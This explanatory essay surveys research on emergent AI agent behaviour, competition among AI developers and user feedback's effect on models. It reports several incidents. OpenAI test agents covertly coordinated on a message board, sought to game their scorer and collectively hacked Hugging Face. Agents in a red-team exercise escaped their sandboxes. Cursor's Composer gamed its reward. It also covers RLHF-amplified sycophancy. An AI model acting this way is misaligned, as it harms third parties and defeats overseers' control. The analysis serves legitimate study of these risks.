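These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the agents had no reason to care which letter won. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave pairs of newer models opposing views on subjective questions and let them argue for ten rounds. Disagreement became rarer, and a simple rule predicted the share of pairs in agreement to within about 7 percentage points on average. Under this rule, a fixed fraction of the disagreeing pairs come to agree in each round, and a fixed fraction of the agreeing pairs start to disagree. If those fractions were 20% and 5%, the share in agreement would approach 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. The drift towards agreement isn't limited to arbitrary letters, though this study tested pairs rather than populations.

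### High prices without an agreement

Some shared habits benefit the agents at other people's expense. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which they buy for 6 coins. Each day, 100 customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 10, each earns 50 × 4 = 200 coins a day. A shop that cuts its price to 9 earns 100 × 3 = 300 that day, but if this starts a price war that leaves both charging 7, each then earns 50 a day. A pricing program that learns from its profits could learn that price cuts reduce them in the long run, without being told to cooperate or communicating with its rival.

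Before language-model agents were common, economists found that simulated agents could develop behavior nobody had designed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple reinforcement learners set prices against one another. Through this interaction in training, the programs learned to charge more than competing firms would and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war.

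Language-model agents can also collude, even though their training ends before they interact. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such agents divided a simulated market between them without being told to. Most experiments of this kind involve very few agents, often only two, under fixed rules. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is also stronger here than in the naming game, because language models are trained on economics textbooks that explain how firms collude, although customers pay the higher price whether or not the agents learned collusion from those textbooks.

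A price war also changes how much a rival earns by undercutting the others, which is never necessary in the naming game. The threat of a price war therefore works like a very simple institution.

### Counting institutions on Moltbook

Claims about richer institutions have centred on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People can't post on it directly, but they can run agents that do. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents that wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. They write that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

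Zhang and colleagues looked for these institutions by searching the posts and comments for keywords, and counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion. One religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and 51 subscribers, about 0.2% of the agents. Keyword counts measure what agents write about, so a post complaining that nobody is in charge could count towards governance just as a post setting up a council could. To show that an institution exists, researchers would need to find a rule, an agent that broke it, a consequence, and a change in how agents behaved afterwards.

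Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training text. Their other measurements suggest little coordination. Almost 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four levels deep. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Nearly half of the communities went silent within an hour of their creation. Institutions can work with little conversation, as tax law does, but they need someone to notice when a member breaks a rule, and agents that rarely read one another's replies are unlikely to notice.

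It is also unclear how many of the posts the agents' owners had asked for. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. The same pattern would also appear if owners switched their agents on during the day and left them alone. Stronger evidence of human control is that 13.7% of agents fell into groups whose naming patterns, timing or duplicate posts suggest a common owner. One such group posted an identical message about a cryptocurrency 2,411 times under 136 names.

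Agents did affect one another to some extent. Zhang and colleagues flagged thousands of posts and comments as attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety guidelines. Agents complied in 4.9% of the responses, warned others or reported the attack in 7.5%, and discussed it as philosophy in 17%. The platform's scores are much weaker evidence of influence. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the study, and another post described a flaw in the voting system.

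Lee and colleagues propose four criteria for a true society of AI agents:

- **Individual objectives.** Each agent pursues its own goal or its user's, even against the goals of others. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that all serve one project don't qualify.
- **Rules and governance.** The platform limits what agents may do and settles conflicts.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make the decisions. Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies form a society of trading firms, not of programs.
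- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact over a long period, with results that studying them one by one wouldn't reveal.

Lee and colleagues conclude that, by these criteria, no true society of AI agents exists yet. Moltbook has the scale, but its public record doesn't show whose goals the agents pursue or who makes their decisions. The naming game has autonomous agents but lacks individual objectives and complexity. The criteria help identify what a system lacks, but they can't settle whether institutions arise without design, because they rest on the assumption that a platform already imposes rules. They would be an awkward fit for a group of agents that made all its own rules, such as the one that appeared in July 2026.

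### The message board at OpenAI

That month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

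OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. One agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for information about how the test would score them.

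Nobody designed the message board, but OpenAI's choices made one more likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names an internal research prototype as the main model behind the incident, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it ran about 95% of the agents involved. During some of the prototype's training and evaluation, OpenAI enabled features that let agents delegate work and communicate. A researcher told the investigators that this kind of training could explain why agents accepted requests from one another, but that question was outside their investigation's scope. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

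The board also had predecessors. Fortune (2026) reports that agents began leaving notes for one another in May, when researchers gave them tasks that should have been impossible. OpenAI wiped an earlier board in early July, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents had built another by a different route two days later. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about that one. If similar conditions keep producing message boards, the conditions probably matter more than any particular agent's idea. But the boards may not be independent inventions, because the prototype could have learned the habit during training. In that case, OpenAI's training would have produced the boards unintentionally.

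### Rules that agents made for one another

The board is better evidence of institutions than Moltbook, because its norms changed what agents did. Agents could ask others to hold off using a shared resource, claim a job or veto a plan. One agent asked the board before emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Agents didn't always follow these norms well. One announced a risky plan, gave others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did.

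Practices also spread by imitation. One agent created a mailbox for its incoming messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of that attempt, had the same idea, and this time others adopted it. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

The agents also divided their labour. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators sampled had received work that started with it. It had taken over from the board's founder, which was running low on its budget for the task. OpenAI's researchers had set both agents' budgets and given the new leader a much larger one, so their design helped determine which agent led.

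These rules still differ from the herders' fine, because agents that ignored a hold seem to have faced no regular penalty. Many appear to have complied simply because they were inclined to cooperate. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to learn something useful to the group, though several of them had already concluded that they would fail and so had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment eventually called off its own attempt as too risky. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether agents with strongly conflicting goals could build institutions.

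Peers also seem to have made agents less restrained. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in, although many noted that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out.

### Whether the group could do more than its members

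Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest case concerns the scoring process, which an agent can't see because it stops running when it submits its answer. On the board, agents that were about to finish arranged for information about the scoring to reach agents that were still running. A lone agent couldn't have done this, however clever it was, because it took several agents that finished at different times and could pass on what they learned.

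Most of the other evidence is weaker. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say it's hard to know without further experiments how difficult some of the milestones were, and hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI didn't use, as far as the investigators know. Agents had spread the mistaken assumption through the board, along with their discoveries.

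The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. They warn that these copies made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was.

No one has compared the group with the same number of agents working alone on the same budget. The thousands of agents that never found the board can't serve as the comparison, because the agents that did find it usually had impossible tasks. A fair test would give the same tasks and budgets to two large sets of agents in a secure environment, provide a message board to only one set, and record which milestones each set reached. If the isolated agents also reached most of the milestones, the number of attempts would explain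 more of the group's results than collaboration would.

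## Does rivalry among developers change what is built and when?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face influenced one another at run time. AI companies also influence one another, by watching each other's models, prices and promises. If competition determines how AI develops, a company should move faster and take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. A company's pace should instead depend mainly on its own chips, data and methods if design and compute drive progress.

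### Many leaders and one steady trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index scores Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held the top score for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

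A company can also overtake its own model, so rivals weren't behind every change. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record has passed from one laboratory to another since GPT-4's release. If both counts use the same data, companies overtook their own models at least five times.

Meanwhile the best score rose by about 15 points a year. A fierce race could produce this pattern, but so could companies that ignored one another. Suppose four companies each improve by 15 points a year, only because they all buy better chips and read the same research. Each releases two models a year, and the releases are evenly spaced. A new model then appears every six and a half weeks, scores about 2 points more than the last one and takes the lead.

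Rivalry could also produce the pattern. A company might put more effort into training because it has lost the lead, or hold back a finished model until a rival beats its current one. If the best score would have risen by only 10 points a year without rivals, competition would account for a third of the progress. We can't tell from the trend, because it covers only what happened with rivals.

GPT-4's year at the top seems to suggest that rivalry speeds progress. The top score stayed flat that year and began to rise once others caught up, and OpenAI may have had less reason to hurry while nobody was close. But GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at release, so the flat year may only reflect how long other companies needed to match it. Reasoning models also arrived in autumn 2024, and they would have raised scores whoever led.

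Rivalry may affect the timing of releases more than the speed of progress. The Decoder notes that the steps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. A company with no rivals could save up its improvements and release one model a year that is 15 points better. A company with a close rival may lose customers while it waits, so it has a reason to release the same improvements a few points at a time. Post-training could also explain the smaller, more frequent steps, because it lets developers improve a model without repeating its pretraining.

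### How fast followers catch up

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap in scores of 8 points. At 15 points a year, four months of progress would be only 5 points, so the leaders have recently moved faster than usual or in larger jumps. The lag is longer on some tasks, at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

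Developers used to take longer to match a rival's model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, though R1 hadn't fully caught up. But the lag grew slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

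According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the top of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Followers might stay close because they copy the leaders, or because everyone has similar chips and ideas. A pause by the leaders would have different effects in the two cases. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and all American developers pause for three months. If the Chinese companies advance on their own, the lag shrinks to four months and stays there. If they can only copy, the lag also shrinks to four months at first. But once they have copied everything the leaders built before the pause, they have nothing new to copy for three months, and the lag returns to seven. A pause therefore reduces the leaders' long-run lead much less if their followers depend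 on copying.

### How one company's decisions could affect another's

Rivalry could speed up AI progress if each company buys more chips because it fears that the others will. *The Epoch Brief* reports that capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, growing by a little over 50% a year. But Epoch AI also describes estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Even a company with no competitors would build data centres if customers wanted more than it could supply.

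Researchers could separate fear of rivals from demand by studying cases where a company expanded for reasons unrelated to customers, such as a local tax break or cheap electricity. If its rivals then raised their own budgets without any rise in demand from their customers, rivalry would be the likely reason. Price cuts may also be attempts to win customers from a rival, but cheaper chips and better algorithms would give even a monopolist reason to charge less.

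Release dates are easier to study because they are public. Suppose a company releases a major model every 12 weeks, so that any three-week period has a 25% chance of containing a release. If it released a model within three weeks after 20 of its rivals' last 40 launches, instead of the expected 10, the dates would probably be connected. The company might be responding to its rivals, but they might also all be waiting for the same new chips or aiming for the same conference. To separate these explanations, researchers would need rival launches whose dates nobody could predict, such as those delayed by a technical fault.

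Companies also pass methods to one another, sometimes deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had published some of its research so that others could benefit. Publishing helps rivals catch up, so a company in a close race has a reason to share less. If companies share less, rivalry could slow the field even as each company works harder.

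Competition for staff may spread precautions among AI developers. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some applicants exaggerate how much the practice mattered in order to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence leads others to race. Anthropic could therefore be making its rivals both more careful and faster. Amodei is an interested party, but researchers could test his account by checking whether a practice spreads first to the companies that compete most for the same staff.

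### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

In the race model, a leader's precautions depend on its lead, and Anthropic has written something close to this into its own rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that in September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and that 11 others have adopted similar ones. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

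Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect in February, dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

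- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

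The promise about a lead matches the race model, while the promise about careful competitors is closer to Askell and colleagues' repeated game, in which a company stays careful as long as the others do. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when leaders in the race model take the fewest precautions. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

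An Anthropic executive attributed the change to rivalry, according to Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But rivals are a convenient excuse for an unpopular decision, and Williams and Freund describe other motives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that some of the highest security standards aren't currently possible for anyone.

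The promise had also been weakening for years. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This version came eight months after GPT-4 lost the lead and the top position began to change often. The timing fits the race model, but one company's policy at three dates isn't enough to show that rivalry caused the change.

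Anthropic weakened a promise about future models but kept the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever really pause. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, which it described as mostly a clarification. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to pause without a lead but doesn't require it to.

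### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, several companies did hold back, even though it delayed their training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped again in September, for 11 days. In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model.

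| Company | What it held back | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
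| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as intended), with no incident behind the delay |

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments in the summer, and Meta delayed its Muse model. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

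OpenAI's pauses led to repairs. During the September pause, it set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, barred internet access before it resumed training. The added precautions still required extra compute after the pauses ended. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitored.

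OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. For now, this counts against Hendrycks's claim that selection favours traits people don't want. It would count for less if models from other companies, equally prone to unauthorised behaviour, took the customers Astra would have had.

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Selection might explain why four companies' models share this trait, if customers reward agents that never give up, but so might similar training methods and badly isolated tests. Shared alarm could also explain why several companies became more cautious at about the same time, without any of them responding to a rival's restraint.

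### Did the companies choose, or did rivals limit them?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it. The delay at his company, Anthropic, is the best evidence that developers can choose and that rivals don't fully determine what they do. No incident forced the delay, OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and began to move over 100 more.

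Still, rivals seem to have influenced how much Anthropic did. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's judgement that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the usual pace, six weeks of progress adds less than 2 points on Epoch's index. The delay also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

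A waiting period that Anthropic announced at the same time gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, while Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, this pressure shortened Anthropic's wait by at least 46 days. But a company might start with a short trial even if it had no rivals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, and he has said that the waiting period may grow.

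The three pauses in the table were all shorter than the seven weeks that a typical model spends in the lead, though Anthropic's could still get longer. The race model would predict short pauses, but quick repairs would also explain them. OpenAI says it resumed once it had fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring, so 11 days may simply be how long the work took. But a company under pressure may decide sooner that the work is finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at the August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of urgency and of preparing for similar development elsewhere.

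Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, about four times as long as the delay of 2026. The difference is consistent with the race model, but Anthropic might have waited longer the first time whatever its rivals did, because it had never sold such a product and wasn't sure how safe it was.

Anthropic may soon provide better evidence. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If a rival has taken a clear lead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals decide when a pause ends. If Anthropic resumes with its stated work unfinished, the race model will look much stronger. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if they could see the safety standard and Anthropic's progress towards it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune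 (2026), wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The evidence so far suggests that companies can choose to hold back for weeks, even while others continue, but they consider how far they would fall behind and are reluctant to promise more than their rivals do. Rivalry visibly affects what they promise and probably has some effect on how long they pause. Its effect on the overall pace of AI is still unknown.

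### The missing comparison

To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the same company with and without a close rival. Pauses are a partial substitute because they briefly remove some of the pressure. For example, after OpenAI stopped training in September, researchers could have checked whether other companies postponed releases, tested their models for longer or bought fewer chips than in similar earlier weeks.

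However, a safety scare makes this comparison unreliable, because other companies may slow down out of fear that their own models have the same fault, not because a rival has stopped. A fire at a rival's data centre would be a better test, since it would delay one company without revealing anything about the safety of the others' models. If the others then slowed down or took more precautions, pressure from that rival had probably been making them hurry. If they carried on as before, their pace would seem to depend on their own chips, methods and plans, or on rivals that were still operating normally.

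## Do users steer what models become?

AI companies compete for users, whose ratings, votes, purchases and posts can change the models. If this interaction drives progress, it should make models more capable, not just more pleasant to use. Users should matter mainly where developers choose to listen to them if progress comes from design instead.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Developers use people's preferences mostly in post-training. A person, often a hired rater rather than a user, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

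The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is an answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

So the chance that people prefer A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.5 more than B, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%.

Suppose raters choose between a flattering answer and a frank one, and pick the flattering one 62% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. Because of that higher score, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattering every time, whereas a model that matched the raters' choices would flatter 62% of the time.

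Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far this goes when training also penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × r),

where β is how hard training pushes for reward. If the model flattered half the time before training, it flatters 62% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 4 and 98% with β = 8. A slight preference among raters has become a strong habit.

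Real preferences don't always favour sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

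How strongly people object also matters. Suppose raters pick the flattering answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery could endanger someone's health. The formula turns these choices into score differences of about 0.4 in each of the nine pairings and −4.6 in the tenth, for an average of about −0.1. Gentle training would then slightly reduce flattery, even though raters preferred it in most pairings.

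Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief may favour answers that agree with it. When chatbots learn from their own users' ratings, the people asking the questions are also the ones rating the answers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

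OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it followed the users' judgment. It finished the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

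This is good evidence that ratings can change a model that hundreds of millions of people use, though OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the ratings contributed. Users influenced the outcome twice. They approved of the update in the trial, and OpenAI monitored their later reactions, among other signals, before withdrawing it. People may like a flattering answer when they rate it but tire of the flattery after two days.

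Ratings also give individual users very little control. OpenAI pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. If 60% of them prefer warm answers and 40% prefer blunt ones, a single model trained on all their ratings will probably become warmer for everyone.

### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models are trained on an audience's choices in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version and to predict what the audience had thought. Another model checked the messages for misleading or false claims.

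| Task | Model | Choices won against untrained version | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less truthful in five of the six cases, although they were instructed to stick to the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. But most of the increases were small. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024.

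Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That shows the pitches had become more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people. Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more truthful. Training another copy on randomly picked versions would show how much of the damage came from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind.

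The results fit Hendrycks's argument that selection can favour deception, but they don't show that rivalry is necessary. Both versions of each message came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained on its customers' choices might get the same result.

### Tuning models to public votes

Developers can also tune their models to a real audience. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

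Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

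Arena replied that all developers may test several versions, and that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but a version that won because voters like its style will keep its advantage. The blogger Simon Willison objected that letting companies pick the best of dozens of versions encourages them to game the site.

Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same budget, each with a different share of data from the site. They compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Arena users and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

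| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This experiment comes close to the test with fixed inputs, since only the mix of training data changed. Data from users made the answers much more appealing without improving the exam score. Some of that appeal may reflect real skill, because the Arena prompts were difficult and many people use the site for mathematics and code. GPT-4o judged the answers in place of human voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

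Recent votes also suggest that a more capable model isn't always more popular. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered Arena's overall ranking with 1,503 points, tied with the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. In the ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first and Opus 4.6 wasn't in the top ten. In ordinary conversations, voters may not ask for anything that only the newer model can do.

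### Learning from each accepted suggestion

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains on what its users do as they work. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, and the user accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

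0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers a lot of distraction but doesn't show that it can write better code.

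Cursor used real-time RL to train its coding agent, Composer (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. Composer also found loopholes in the training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's developers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

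Live feedback still only supplements training in simulated environments, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the main way coding models learn. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, the agent has to rebuild a feature that another agent deleted, and the program's own tests check whether it succeeded.

### When AI text returns as training data

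Users also influence later models by posting AI-written text that developers then collect. They post what they find funny, useful or alarming, which is how Bing's Sydney character got into other companies' models.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on text from its previous version. The output became narrower and finally turned into nonsense, which they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first. If 1% of texts contain a certain dialect word and each new model learns from 100 texts, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of those texts contains the word. Once a model has stopped using the word, its successors can't learn it from that model's text.

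Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models didn't collapse if developers kept the original human text and added AI text to it. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the data accumulate. Developers now also produce AI-written training data on purpose and filter it, as Cursor does with its tests. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly for developers who recycle text carelessly. Users' sharing habits can still influence a model's style long before any collapse.

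### Abilities or manners?

Ratings and votes have so far changed models' style more clearly than their abilities. Paying customers may have more influence on abilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a 10- to 100-fold increase in the use of coding models, which gives companies a strong reason to train models to write code and to act as agents on long tasks. Revenue also pays for compute, which can improve all of a model's abilities.

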